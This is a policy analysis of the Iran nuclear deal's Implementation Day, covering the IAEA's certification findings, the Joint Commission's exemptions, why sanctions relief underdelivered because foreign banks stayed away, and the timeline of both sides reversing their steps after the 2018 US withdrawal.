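In its report, the IAEA first confirmed that Iran had taken the actions in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 of Annex V, then set out 40 findings under those eleven paragraph numbers. Most findings also cite the paragraph of Annex I that Iran had met, so a reader can check them against the deal.

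| Paragraph | Subject | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | Arak reactor | 6 | The old core vessel is unusable |
| 15.2 | Heavy water | 2 | Iran has no more than 130 tonnes |
| 15.3 | Enrichment capacity | 3 | The main Natanz plant has no more than 5,060 IR-1s |
| 15.4 | Centrifuge research | 11 | Welded pipes stop Iran from drawing off enriched uranium |
| 15.5 | Fordow | 7 | No nuclear material remains there |
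| 15.6 | Other enrichment matters | 3 | Iran has handed over its long-term enrichment plan |
| 15.7 | Uranium stocks | 2 | Iran has no more than 300 kg of low-enriched gas or its equivalent |
| 15.8 | Centrifuge manufacturing | 1 | Iran is not making replacement IR-1s |
| 15.9 | Transparency measures | 1 | Arrangements for the new monitoring are complete |
| 15.10 | Additional Protocol and design information | 2 | Iran has given formal notice that it will apply both |
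| 15.11 | Centrifuge parts | 2 | Inspectors have checked an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows |

Every IAEA finding applies "as of 16 January 2016". The IAEA did not grade Iran's progress, and the deal did not provide for partial completion, so Iran could not claim most of the relief by completing most of the steps. Even a small omission, such as a missing form describing centrifuge types, would have held up the relief as surely as 5,000 surplus centrifuges, so all the parties had a reason to settle small problems quickly.

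The IAEA certified that Iran was within the limits without giving the amounts. In 2014 its monthly reports had given Iran's uranium gas to a tenth of a kilogram, but the certification report gave the stock only as "no more than 300 kg". That was enough for a government deciding whether to lift sanctions, but outside analysts could not tell how close Iran was to the limit or what the inspectors had counted.

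Some findings were also firmer than others, because inspectors could count centrifuges and look at a blocked reactor vessel but could not check the absence of an activity as directly. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was not enriching above 3.67% "at any of its declared nuclear facilities", and the main plant was not enriching at all that day. It also stated, without limiting the claim to declared facilities, that Iran was not building or testing unlisted types of centrifuge. But its wider access under the Additional Protocol began only that day, so this finding could have covered only what inspectors could already see.

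### Why a body outside the deal certified it

The IAEA (2016), which was not a party to the JCPOA, established whether Iran had completed the steps. Neither Tehran nor Washington would have accepted the other's word on this, and the IAEA already had inspectors, instruments and legal rights in Iran under a 1974 safeguards agreement. Governments kept control of the sanctions, and the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal for the parties, settled what the terms meant.

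The IAEA did not have to judge whether the limits were strict enough, or whether Iran had secret plants. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer writing for a non-proliferation research centre, stressed the next day that the Broader Conclusion takes years even in the best circumstances, as in South Africa in the 1990s (Rockwood 2016). Even on the deal itself, the Institute for Science and International Security held in its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* that judging full compliance was up to the Joint Commission and governments.

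The condition did not cover Iran's missiles either. Iran had tested two ballistic missiles in October and November 2015, in violation of a Security Council resolution that was still in force. The IAEA's report ended that resolution along with the others. On 17 January 2016, the US Treasury imposed new sanctions on eleven people and organisations involved in the missile programme (Davenport, 2016, *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*).

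### The day in Vienna

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, announced the result in Vienna. In their *Joint statement* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2016), they declared that the UN sanctions were lifted, that the legal acts the EU had prepared were now in effect, and that the United States was ceasing to apply its nuclear-related sanctions. The Council of the EU (2016) formally noted the IAEA's report, which was the last step its own law required.

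The follow-up took a few more days. On 17 January the Security Council announced that it had removed Iran's Bank Sepah, whose assets had been frozen since 2007, from its sanctions list, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* (2016). Amano called a Board meeting to present the report and flew to Tehran. He planned a new office in the safeguards department to replace the IAEA's Iran Task Force.

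White House spokesman Josh Earnest later said that the date, which no deadline had forced, depended on when the IAEA could verify that Iran had finished, according to a Reuters report carried by the 5 Towns Jewish Times.

### The prisoners and the money

The United States and Iran also announced a prisoner exchange that weekend. The State Department (2016) confirmed in August that the US government had paid Iran about $1.3 billion in interest on 19 January, under a settlement at the tribunal in The Hague that handles claims between the two countries. National Review's *Why Was Iran Given Secret Exemptions from Key Nuclear-Deal Requirements?* (2016) argued that the timing of the exchange was no coincidence.

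It may not have been, since the same two governments were dealing with all these subjects at once. But neither prisoners nor payments were on the IAEA's list, and its report would have ended the UN resolutions whether or not anyone had been released. The US relief is a little less clear, because it also needed Kerry's confirmation. Announcing the three agreements weeks apart would have made it easier to argue that the nuclear condition was separate.

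### Monitoring that had to be ready

Most of the relief took effect at once, so the inspectors needed their new monitoring in place by the same day. Paragraph 15.9 put this vaguely, requiring Iran to complete the "modalities and facilities-specific arrangements" for the transparency measures in Annex I. The IAEA made the item more concrete by confirming six things that Iran had done:

- It had permitted electronic seals and online enrichment monitors.
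- It had helped set up automatic collection of readings from installed instruments.
- It had arranged long-term visas and working space for inspectors.
- It had let the IAEA monitor all uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore, on its way to the conversion plant at Esfahan.
- It had supplied the information needed to verify how much of this powder it produced and held.
- It had allowed regular access to the relevant buildings at Natanz, and daily access on request.

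The new online monitor measures the gas's enrichment level on site. Previously, inspectors had to send samples to the IAEA's laboratories, which took three weeks or longer. A detector on the outlet pipe measures gamma rays from uranium-235, which indicate how much of that isotope is in the gas. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas, and an on-site computer compares the two to find the enrichment level. The equipment encrypts its data, has a backup battery and is sealed to reveal tampering. The IAEA still took some samples as a check.

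The IAEA had sped up development of the device because of the JCPOA, so for a time a delay in the agency's own preparations could have delayed Implementation Day. To avoid this problem, the finding required that Iran had "permitted" such devices, so a technical fault at the IAEA would not have counted against Iran.

Monitoring uranium ore and centrifuge parts addressed a weakness in the breakout estimates, which covered only declared plants. A secret enrichment plant would need both uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors tracked uranium from the mill and rotor tubes from the workshop, Iran would have to hide a whole supply chain as well as the plant. Iran agreed to this monitoring for 20 years at centrifuge workshops and 25 years at uranium mines and mills.

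The legal steps were quicker. Iran gave notice that it would apply the Additional Protocol and agreed to follow modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Without this rule, a state can wait until shortly before nuclear material arrives.

By June 2016, surveillance systems in Iran were sending the IAEA 25% more images and data a day than before Implementation Day. The number of staff working on Iran had risen by almost a quarter in a year, and they covered 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations.

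Iran did not have to finish every step before receiving sanctions relief. Paragraph 15.12 of Annex V, in the copy published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gave Iran another year for two tasks at Fordow. Iran had already done the main work there, so these tasks mattered much less for breakout. It was sensible not to make sanctions relief depend on them, although this meant Iran would receive the main benefit before completing them.

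### The exemptions

Albright and Stricker (2016) reported on 1 September, in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, that Iran had not met every limit as written. They said that in the weeks before Implementation Day, the Joint Commission had secretly exempted some uranium, heavy water and facilities. A senior official told them that without the exemptions, some of Iran's nuclear facilities would not have complied in time. Their institute had taken no position on whether the deal should go ahead.

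They described four decisions:

- Low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste did not count towards the 300 kg limit.
- Iran could keep near-20% uranium that had contaminated laboratories.
- Iran could go on using 19 hot cells larger than the deal's limit of 6 cubic metres. A hot cell is a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material, and a large one could be used to separate plutonium from spent fuel.
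- Iran could store heavy water above the 130-tonne limit in Oman, under its own control, before it had found a buyer.

The State Department (2016) replied the same day. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said that Iran's commitments had not been loosened, that the JCPOA made the Commission's work confidential, and that the administration had briefed Congress. He also said Iran had not exceeded 300 kg of "usable" low-enriched uranium at any time since Implementation Day. Reporters objected that the word "usable" was not in the deal, which limits uranium hexafluoride gas "or the equivalent" in other chemical forms. Kirby would not say whether the Commission had granted exemptions.

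Under Annex IV (published by the EEAS), the Commission generally decided by consensus, so Washington must have accepted these decisions. On 23 December 2016, the IAEA circulated eight of the Commission's documents at the EU's request. The covering letter described them as mere clarifications, according to VOA. Iran's foreign ministry also published seven of them to prevent what it called baseless reports in the Western media (IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016)).

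The documents confirmed the main points of Albright and Stricker's account and added the conditions attached. The decision on uranium, dated 6 January 2016, appears in French in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017). The decision excluded waste "considered unrecoverable" provided that Iran stored it under safeguards and, for 15 years, built no plant to recover the uranium. Iran also had to run depleted uranium through the equipment that had converted gas enriched to nearly 20%, to dilute the uranium stuck inside to 3.67% or less.

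The JCPOA allowed larger hot cells with the Joint Commission's approval, so Iran's hot cells needed no exemption from the text. The Joint Commission (2016) approved them on 14 January, on condition that the IAEA kept verifying how Iran used them. The volumes below are calculated from the dimensions in that decision.

| Location | Cells | Volume of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran research reactor | 2, separate | 16.1 m³ |
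| Tehran medical isotope centre | 3, interconnected | 46.6 m³ |
| Tehran medical isotope centre | 6, interconnected | 11.5 m³ |
| Karaj medical isotope centre | 8, interconnected | 9.2 m³ |

The largest cells were nearly eight times the normal limit. Iran already used them for isotopes and had operated five of the 19, including the largest, under IAEA monitoring.

The heavy-water decision of the same day was looser. The Joint Commission (2016) required Iran to move its excess heavy water abroad before Implementation Day, to be held there under IAEA verification until Iran sold it. The decision set no deadline for the sale beyond the word "expeditious". Iran later sold 32 tonnes to the United States, about a quarter of the amount it was allowed to hold.

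One of the Commission's decisions made Iran's obligations stricter. On 24 December the Joint Commission (2015) required Iran to irradiate all its fresh fuel for the Tehran reactor before Implementation Day, and for 15 years to keep that fuel radioactive enough to be hard to handle. Iran also had to send unfinished near-20% fuel plates abroad. It could get them back in batches of no more than 5 kg, each only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had used the previous one.

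### How much uranium was involved

The decision of 6 January capped only one category, the samples and standards used to calibrate instruments. Iran could keep up to 6 kg of uranium enriched to 5% and up to 1 kg enriched to nearly 20% in this form. Together these amounts would contain about 0.5 kg of uranium-235, roughly 2% of the amount needed for one bomb.

There was no cap on the waste, and Albright and Stricker did not know the amount. Global News' *Iran nuclear deal documents released by world powers* reported that Iran had more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium when the parties agreed to the deal. It is unclear whether this was the weight of the waste or only of the uranium in it, and the difference could be large.

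In the worse case, all 100 kg was uranium enriched to 3.67%. That would be equivalent to about 150 kg of gas, half the limit, and contain about 3.7 kg of uranium-235, a sixth of the amount needed for a bomb. The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimates imply that Iran's breakout time with a stock of 300 kg was about 51 weeks. Linear interpolation between its figures for 300 kg and 1,800 kg suggests that another 150 kg would shorten that by nearly three weeks, if Iran could recover all the uranium. If most of the 100 kg was rags, filters and sludge, the effect would be negligible.

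The near-20% contamination is harder to estimate. A month before Implementation Day, the Institute for Science and International Security put Iran's total stock of near-20% uranium at about 228 kg. If 1% of it had ended up as contamination, Iran would have kept a little over 2 kg, containing less than half a kilogram of uranium-235.

Albright argued that "unrecoverable" was the wrong word because it depended on a promise not to build a recovery plant, and Iran would build one in secret if it decided to make a bomb (Lifhits (2016), in *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*). He was right that chemists could probably extract some of the uranium, but a government racing to make a weapon would gain little from processing waste to save a few weeks. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran’s Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* made the better criticism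 that, although the reported exemptions were minor, the Commission could grant more important ones without the public knowing.

The Commission handled a later case better. Uranium stuck in the powder plant still counted towards the limit in 2016. In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) agreed to exclude it permanently once Iran had flushed the main equipment with depleted uranium and the IAEA had verified that what came out was no more enriched than natural uranium. The uranium was also excluded during the flushing, for up to 120 days. Albright (2017), in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, doubted that the mixing would be complete but called the approach an improvement because the earlier decision had not required Iran to dilute the waste.

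### Where certification can go wrong

Even without a legal deadline, governments that have announced that a great success is days away will be reluctant to delay it over a minor problem, such as a box of contaminated filters. A cluster of decisions just before the end can be a sign of such pressure, and the Commission dated at least four of its decisions 14 January, two days before the report. This is weak evidence of corner-cutting, because two of them, on describing centrifuges and measuring their performance, were items on the IAEA's list. Those two also show that Iran could not complete the list alone, since another party could have delayed the relief by refusing to agree on their form.

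What happened afterwards is a better test of haste. Iran briefly exceeded the heavy-water limit within weeks, and Kirby said the IAEA had caught it and Iran had corrected it. Albright and Stricker reported that the plant was producing heavy water at a rate of more than 25 tonnes a year instead of the expected 16. Iran had evidently been close to the limit on Implementation Day.

Vague requirements are visible in the certificate because the inspectors can only repeat them. The finding on paragraph 15.9 repeats the requirement almost word for word. Without the six specific measures that the IAEA added, nobody could have used the report to show later that Iran had withdrawn something it once allowed.

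Quiet waivers are harder to spot because a certificate can be accurate under a private definition but misleading under the public one. The IAEA certified compliance with the 300 kg limit without mentioning the decision of 6 January. The public learned of that decision only when Albright and Stricker described the waste exemption more than seven months later. Kirby then defended the limit using the word "usable", which was not in the deal. An added qualifier like this can point to a private definition. The Commission could have prevented the confusion by publishing its decisions before sanctions relief and letting the IAEA attach them to its certificate, along with the measured stock and a list of what it had left out.

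## Delivering the sanctions relief: what was promised and what Iran received

The IAEA's report of 16 January 2016 triggered most of the sanctions relief the same day. President Rouhani announced on 17 January that Iran's economy had become "a global one", as Davenport reported in *Iran, P5+1 Mark Deal Implementation Day*. In April the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said three months of relief had produced "almost nothing".

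Both men exaggerated. Iran's oil exports recovered quickly and produced most of its economic growth in the first year, but the large international banks that finance trade and investment stayed away.

### What the governments lifted and what they kept

The table is based mainly on the guidance that the U.S. Department of the Treasury issued on Implementation Day.

| Area | Lifted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
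| Oil and petrochemicals | US secondary sanctions on both sectors; the EU oil embargo | The ban on American companies buying Iranian oil |
| Banking | US secondary sanctions on dealing with Iran's central bank and other named banks, buying its government debt, or connecting its banks to payment messaging | The ban on passing Iranian payments through US banks |
| Shipping and insurance | US secondary sanctions on shipping, shipbuilding, port operators and the insurance of permitted trade | Penalties for serving anyone still on the US sanctions list |
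| Other trade | US secondary sanctions on cars, gold, steel, aluminium, coal and some software | Sanctions on weapons-related trade |
| Money abroad | US limits on where Iran could spend or move its oil revenue | The freeze on Iranian assets inside the United States |
| Sanctions lists | Many names, including the national oil and tanker companies | More than 200 firms and people listed on non-nuclear grounds |

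EU relief was "more sweeping" than American relief, according to the law firm Steptoe's *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions Relief*. European banks with American business therefore had to follow two sets of rules that no longer matched.

US sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights still applied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, and to Mahan Air, Iran's second-largest airline. Kimball noted that the UN also kept an embargo on heavy arms for five years and restrictions on missiles for eight.

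The ban on dollar clearing did the most to limit the value of the sanctions relief. When a bank in Oman pays a bank in Germany in dollars, the money normally passes through accounts at US banks. Until November 2008, US banks could handle such a payment for Iran's benefit if it began and ended with non-Iranian foreign banks. Bankers called this a U-turn transaction because the money entered the US system and left again. The United States did not restore the permission in 2016.

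Iran could avoid the dollar by selling oil for euros, but it already held large sums in currencies such as Indian rupees, South Korean won and Omani rials. Banks found it hard to convert these into euros without first converting them into dollars.

### How much money was frozen

Opponents of the deal often claimed that Iran would receive $150 billion. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, called this incorrect and put the figure at about $55 billion, according to HuffPost's *Treasury*. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

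US officials put Iran's frozen assets abroad at $100–125 billion, according to The National Interest's *Iran's Post-Sanctions Financial Windfall Was Overstated. What Does That Mean for Policy?* Lew told the Senate in July 2015 that Iran would have free use of about $50 billion. He said Iran had committed another $20 billion to projects with China and that tens of billions more were bad loans, as The Fiscal Times' *Lew* reported.

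*Iran's 'Frozen' Assets*, by Patrick Clawson, research director of the Washington Institute, covers some of those loans. An Iranian central bank official had said that firms under the oil ministry lent $22.4 billion for energy projects in China and that the borrowers could not repay. These figures roughly account for the gap between the total and the usable amount.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
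|---|---|
| Frozen assets, at the low end of the official range | 100 |
| Committed to projects with China | −20 |
| Doubtful loans for energy projects in China | −22 |
| Remainder | about 58 |

The match with Lew's estimate is only approximate, because the two Chinese items may overlap and Iran had other bad loans.

Clawson also pointed out that most of the usable money did not belong to the Iranian government. Asian customers had paid Iran's national oil company in dollars, which the company sold to the central bank for rials. The government had received its share of those rials long before. Releasing the dollars would help the central bank pay for imports and support the currency, but would not add to the government's budget. The main exception was about $6 billion that foreign companies still owed for oil, including $2.3 billion from Shell.

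This weakened the critics' argument that Iran would spend the whole sum on missiles and allied militias. But Clawson accepted that freer banking would make it easier for Iran to disguise payments to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supports.

Iran recovered the money slowly. On 11 February 2016, Stephen Mull of the State Department told Congress that Iran had gained access to about $100 billion, half of it already tied up, according to Jewish Journal (2016). But in April, John Kerry said Iran had so far received only about $3 billion, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported. The figures differ because Mull was describing the money Iran could now legally access, and Kerry the money it had received. Critics overlooked this difference. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-417*, the transcript of a hearing that May, includes a claim that Iran had gained "prompt access" to about $100 billion.

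The best later figure comes from the International Monetary Fund's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017). By February 2017, 13 months after Implementation Day, Iran had gained the release of about $30 billion in frozen assets and oil receipts. That was a little over half of what US officials had predicted. The total does not seem to include the $1.7 billion that the United States paid to settle an old dispute over military equipment, described in The Iran Primer's *US-Iran Financial Settlement Controversy*.

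### Oil exports, growth and investment

The next table uses data from the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). Iranian years end on 20 March, so the first column includes the first two months of relief. The last column contains estimates made just before that year ended.

| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, million barrels a day | 1.45 | 2.15 | 2.46 |
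| Oil and gas export revenue | $26.9 billion | $49.8 billion | $63.7 billion |
| Growth of the whole economy | −1.6% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Growth outside oil | −3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Foreign direct and equity investment, net | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Official reserves at the end of the year | $128.4 billion | $120.7 billion | $111.7 billion |

Oil exports were the clear success of the sanctions relief. Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels a day at the start of 2012 but only 1.1 million in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. Two years after Implementation Day, exports had almost returned to their early 2012 level. The barrels Iran sold beyond the 2015/16 rate were worth about $11 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the second, at each year's average price. The rest of the increase in crude revenue came from higher prices.

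The first year's recovery came mostly from oil, whose output grew by 61.6% and accounted for nearly four-fifths of the economy's 12.5% growth. Growth then spread to services and construction, but incomes were still at the level of a decade earlier. Unemployment rose from 11.0% to 12.4% in the first full year, and in late 2017 people protested in the streets of several cities.

Iran's non-oil economy did better than people thought at the time. In February 2017 the IMF expected it to grow by 0.8% that year, but a year later the IMF raised the figure to 3.3%. Iranian complaints about the relief in 2016 therefore drew on early estimates that were too low.

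But Iran had trouble collecting what it earned. It ran a current-account surplus, earning more abroad than it spent there, of $16.3 billion in 2016/17 and an estimated $18.4 billion the next year. Yet its reserves fell in both years. The IMF blamed capital leaving the country and difficulty in transferring export earnings home. Net trade credit, which includes money that foreign customers owe for goods already delivered, increased by $14.1 billion in the first year and an estimated $27.2 billion in the second.

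Foreign investment was the biggest disappointment. The government hoped to attract $100 billion for oil and gas alone, but the whole economy received only about $3.2 billion in two years. Officials approved many more projects in 2016 than before, but the IMF expected investors to carry them out only gradually.

Aircraft deliveries were also slow. In December 2016 Iran's national airline ordered 100 planes from Airbus and 80 from Boeing. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none. Both companies needed US licences, Airbus because its planes contain American parts. Manufacturers normally take years to fill such large orders, so the low number is weaker evidence that sanctions relief failed than it may appear.

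### Why the large banks stayed away

A bank usually makes payments in another country through an account at a local bank, an arrangement called a correspondent relationship. Iran's banks had 633 of these in 2006, about 50 in 2014 and 238 by the end of 2016, according to central bank figures in *Islamic Republic of Iran Selected Issues*, a study by IMF staff (Basdevant, Cakir and colleagues, 2017). The study found that the new partners were all small or medium-sized banks. The IMF's main report described the 2016 number as half the 2006 level, but by these figures it was 38%.

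In February 2016 SWIFT, the banks' international messaging system, reconnected Iran's central bank and 15 other Iranian banks after almost four years, which made payments cheaper and faster. But large banks were still missing, and this mattered most for investment, because a small bank can handle a shipment of machine parts much more easily than it can finance a gas field.

Large banks feared US penalties after several had paid heavy fines for breaking sanctions. Suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million a year from Iranian business and sees a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion fine. The expected loss from the fine is also $10 million, so on average the business earns nothing, even before the bank pays for lawyers and customer checks. Refusing legal business to avoid the risk of a penalty is called overcompliance, and it was a sensible choice for a bank with large American operations.

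The Revolutionary Guards made the sanctions risk harder to judge. A foreign bank could still face secondary sanctions if it knowingly handled a significant transaction for someone on the US list, and complex ownership hid who controlled many Iranian companies. In February 2016, Hormats wrote in *Post-Sanctions Economic Opportunities and Risks in Iran* of the "enormous influence of clerical and military interests" in the economy. Seif replied to such concerns that investors could hire Iranian firms to check their customers, but Basdevant and colleagues called the checks extremely difficult and costly.

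Iran's own rules were another obstacle. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, had been calling for countermeasures against Iran since 2008. Iran's parliament passed a law against terrorist financing in March 2016. In June the FATF suspended the countermeasures for a year but kept Iran on its blacklist. By March 2018, Iran still had not finished the promised legal changes.

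Iranian banks were also in poor financial health. By mid-2017 borrowers had stopped repaying 11.4% of the banks' loans, and the banks' capital had fallen to 4.9% of risk-weighted assets. A foreign bank could reasonably have avoided dealing with these banks even without sanctions.

Companies planning long projects had to consider how long the relief would last. In November 2016 Iran signed a five-year, $4.8 billion agreement with China and the French company Total to develop the South Pars gas field. If each nuclear waiver lasted 120 days, the United States would have had to renew the waivers about 15 times before the project ended. In January 2018 the Trump administration renewed them for 120 days but demanded substantial changes to the deal.

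The 2016 US election made these doubts more serious. In December Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act for ten years, which kept in place the law behind some of the waived sanctions. In February 2017 the Trump administration added 13 people and 12 companies to its sanctions list after an Iranian missile test. The IMF's mission chief for Iran later cited the uncertainty caused by Trump's threats, according to bne IntelliNews' *IMF sees economic recovery in Iranian non-oil sectors*.

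### What the negotiators could have foreseen

| Cause of the shortfall | What they could know in July 2015 | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' fear of fines | Most banks had avoided the interim deal's relief | Mainly the United States |
| No dollar clearing | The United States had ended it in 2008 and had not agreed to restore it | The United States |
| Hidden ownership by the Revolutionary Guards | The Guards were on the US list, and non-nuclear sanctions would stay | Iran |
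| Weak rules on money laundering | Iran had been on the FATF's blacklist for years | Iran |
| Short waivers | US law limited how long a waiver could last | The US Congress |
| The 2016 election | The date, but not the result | Neither government |

Only the election result was unpredictable, and the risk it posed to the deal was clear. Most senators opposed the deal in September 2015, and a president could leave it without asking Congress.

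The parties could not have solved all these problems in the agreement's text. Congress would not have repealed the sanctions laws in 2015, and Iran's leaders were unlikely to give up the Guards' businesses to satisfy foreign banks. But the negotiators could have allowed for a slow start. Instead, Iran's government raised expectations of a quick recovery, which left it open to criticism when the banks did not return.

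### Seif's complaint and the American answer

In Washington on 15 April 2016, the day after meeting Lew, Seif complained that Iran was generally unable to use its frozen funds abroad and that the other parties had not honoured their obligations. He wanted them to assure banks in person that they would not be punished, or to change US rules so that U-turn transactions could resume. Otherwise, he warned, the JCPOA "breaks up under its own terms" (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *A Conversation with Valiollah Seif on the Future of the Iranian Economy*).

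He anticipated the reply that Iran's own conduct was keeping banks away. He said the other governments had known about that conduct before they signed and had still promised relief. Under questioning, he softened his claim, saying he did not mean "that no improvement has been made".

Two days earlier, Adam Szubin, the acting US Treasury under secretary responsible for sanctions, had set out the American position in a speech reprinted in The Iran Primer's *Treasury on Outstanding Iran Issues*. He said that the United States had lifted every sanction it promised to lift but had never guaranteed economic results, which depended on thousands of businesses. He called the JCPOA "an international arrangement, not a cashier's check". He also ruled out restoring U-turn transactions and said that Iran had to fix the problems in its own markets.

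The State Department also denied blocking the money. Its Persian-language spokesman, Alan Eyre, said on 19 April that the United States was meeting its obligations, according to Azernews' *US isn’t blocking Iranian assets abroad*. Kerry and Zarif met the same week to discuss the problem.

Szubin had the stronger case on the specific sanctions, because Washington had openly kept its primary embargo and Iran had signed a text that did not restore dollar clearing. Paragraph 26 of the JCPOA gave Seif some support, since the United States promised there to use its best efforts in good faith to prevent interference with Iran benefiting fully from the relief. Szubin himself accepted a duty to honour the spirit of the deal and to work for "practical access" to the released funds. By that standard, $3 billion in three months was a poor result, whoever was at fault.

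### Guidance, assurances and a failed licence

The US government first tried to explain the rules better. In March 2016 it updated the Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016). A further update clarified that foreign companies with American senior managers could do business with Iran, according to Financial Tribune's *Third-Country Entities With Top US Management May Engage With Iran*. US officials also travelled abroad to brief banks and companies, State Department spokesman John Kirby said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Obama Admin Unsure If Iran Spent $3 Billion in New Cash*.

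The same article reported that the administration had asked US states to drop their own sanctions on Iran. Thirty-two states had such sanctions in June 2016, including New York, where most global US banks operate. Most restricted pension investments in companies that did business in Iran, or government contracts with them.

Guidance can help a bank understand the rules, but it does little to ease the fear that a customer will turn out to belong to the Guards or that the next president will change the policy. A comfort letter, in which a regulator confirms that it will not penalise a particular transaction, would have come closer to the assurance Seif wanted. But the letter covers only the facts the bank has disclosed, and it cannot prevent a later government from restoring the sanctions on future business.

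The Treasury went further in one case. In February 2016 it secretly licensed the conversion of $5.7 billion that Iran held in Omani rials at Bank Muscat, according to PBS's *Secret Obama-era permit let Iran convert funds to dollars*. The bank would have exchanged the rials for dollars and the dollars for euros, which Iran could spend more easily. The plan failed because two US banks refused to take part, Israel Hayom (2018) reported.

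The licence became public in June 2018, when Republicans on a Senate subcommittee published their investigation. The Obama administration had assured Congress that Iran would not get access to the US financial system, and the Republicans accused it of misleading lawmakers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Admin Granted Iran Access to U.S. Financial System Despite Sanctions* (2018). The criticism was largely fair, because two months after the Treasury issued the licence, Szubin publicly denied any plan to give Iran such access. One conversion was, however, much narrower than a return to U-turn transactions.

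The failure is also the clearest evidence that legal permission was not enough. The sum was about a tenth of what US officials expected Iran to recover, and the banks refused to handle the transaction even though the government had specifically approved it.

### Measuring relief by results

Iran had to complete a numbered list of nuclear steps, such as removing centrifuges, and the IAEA checked that the physical work had been done. The United States and the EU completed their part on Implementation Day by changing laws, issuing waivers and removing names from sanctions lists, but nobody was responsible for confirming that Iran could then move its money.

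The parties had used a more concrete measure in the interim deal, specifying how many dollars Iran should receive and when. They could have done the same for the frozen funds. An annex could have listed the main accounts, their balances, and a date by which Iran should be able to transfer a stated amount in a currency it could use. An independent auditor could then have confirmed each transfer.

Under such a rule, the $5.7 billion in Oman would have counted as a specific missed delivery in early 2016. The parties would have had to find another route for that money, instead of arguing about whether the relief as a whole was working. They could also have tried a small transfer before Implementation Day, while Iran still had most of its uranium and a reason to insist on a solution.

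This approach would not work for every economic benefit. No government can promise that a company will build a refinery, and growth depends on oil prices and Iran's own policies. If the deal had guaranteed a level of investment, Iran could have tested missiles, frightened investors away and then accused the other side of breaking its word. Governments have far more control over a transfer from a foreign central bank, a payment channel or how long they take to decide on a licence.

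Iran would have had to do some of the work. A bank cannot safely open an account for a company whose owners it cannot identify, so the annex could have paired each banking measure with a step by Iran, such as publishing a register of company owners or passing the laws the FATF had requested. If a payment channel then failed to open, the parties could have checked which government had not taken its step.

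## How quickly each side could undo its steps

In 2016 the parties could only estimate how reversible each step was. They found out after President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Over the next seven years each side reversed most of its steps, and the IAEA recorded the exact dates of many of Iran's reversals.

### The US withdrawal

Trump ordered his government to restore all the lifted sanctions within 180 days. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) explains that the State Department immediately revoked the main waivers and issued temporary ones so that companies could wind down their business with Iran.

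After the first deadline, 6 August 2018, the United States again penalised trade in gold, steel, aluminium, coal and cars, purchases of Iranian government debt, and large transactions in rials. It also revoked the licences for aircraft sales. After the second deadline, 4 November, it reimposed the sanctions on oil, shipping, insurance, the central bank and payment messaging.

If a foreign company had signed a contract before 8 May and fully delivered the goods before a deadline, it could still collect payment after that deadline. The Treasury could have given less notice, as it did in July 2026, when it gave buyers of Iranian oil only ten days.

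Iran had exported almost 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in the year before the withdrawal. The United States at first let eight governments keep buying some Iranian oil, but ended those exemptions in May 2019. By that summer most estimates put exports below half a million barrels a day. At $60 a barrel, losing two million barrels a day costs about $44 billion a year. Exports partly recovered later, mostly through sales to Chinese refiners willing to risk US sanctions.

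Investors also left quickly. Total gave up the South Pars gas project in August 2018, and its Chinese partner followed in 2019.

The European Union kept its sanctions relief in place and told European companies not to obey the restored US sanctions. Most large companies obeyed them anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market than in Iran. The US decision alone therefore removed most of the practical value of the European relief, although that relief remained in law until September 2025.

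### Iran's reversals, by date

Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for more than a year after the US withdrawal. On 8 May 2019 it began dropping its commitments one at a time. The table compares the two sides. For Iran, the starting date is the date of a public announcement, a law or a notice to the IAEA.

| Step reversed | Decision or notice | Effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US relief on metals, cars and government debt | 8 May 2018 | After 6 August 2018 | 90 days |
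| US relief on oil, shipping and banking | 8 May 2018 | After 4 November 2018 | 180 days |
| Iran's 300 kg uranium limit | 8 May 2019 | 1 July 2019 | 54 days |
| Iran's 3.67% enrichment limit | 7 July 2019 | 8 July 2019 | 1 day |
| Limits on centrifuge research | 5 September 2019 | Reinstallation under way by 25 September | 20 days or less |
| Ban on enrichment at Fordow | 5 November 2019 | 9 November 2019 | 4 days |
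| Enrichment to 20% | 31 December 2020 | 4 January 2021 | 4 days |
| Extra monitoring and the Additional Protocol | Law of December 2020 | 23 February 2021 | Under 3 months |
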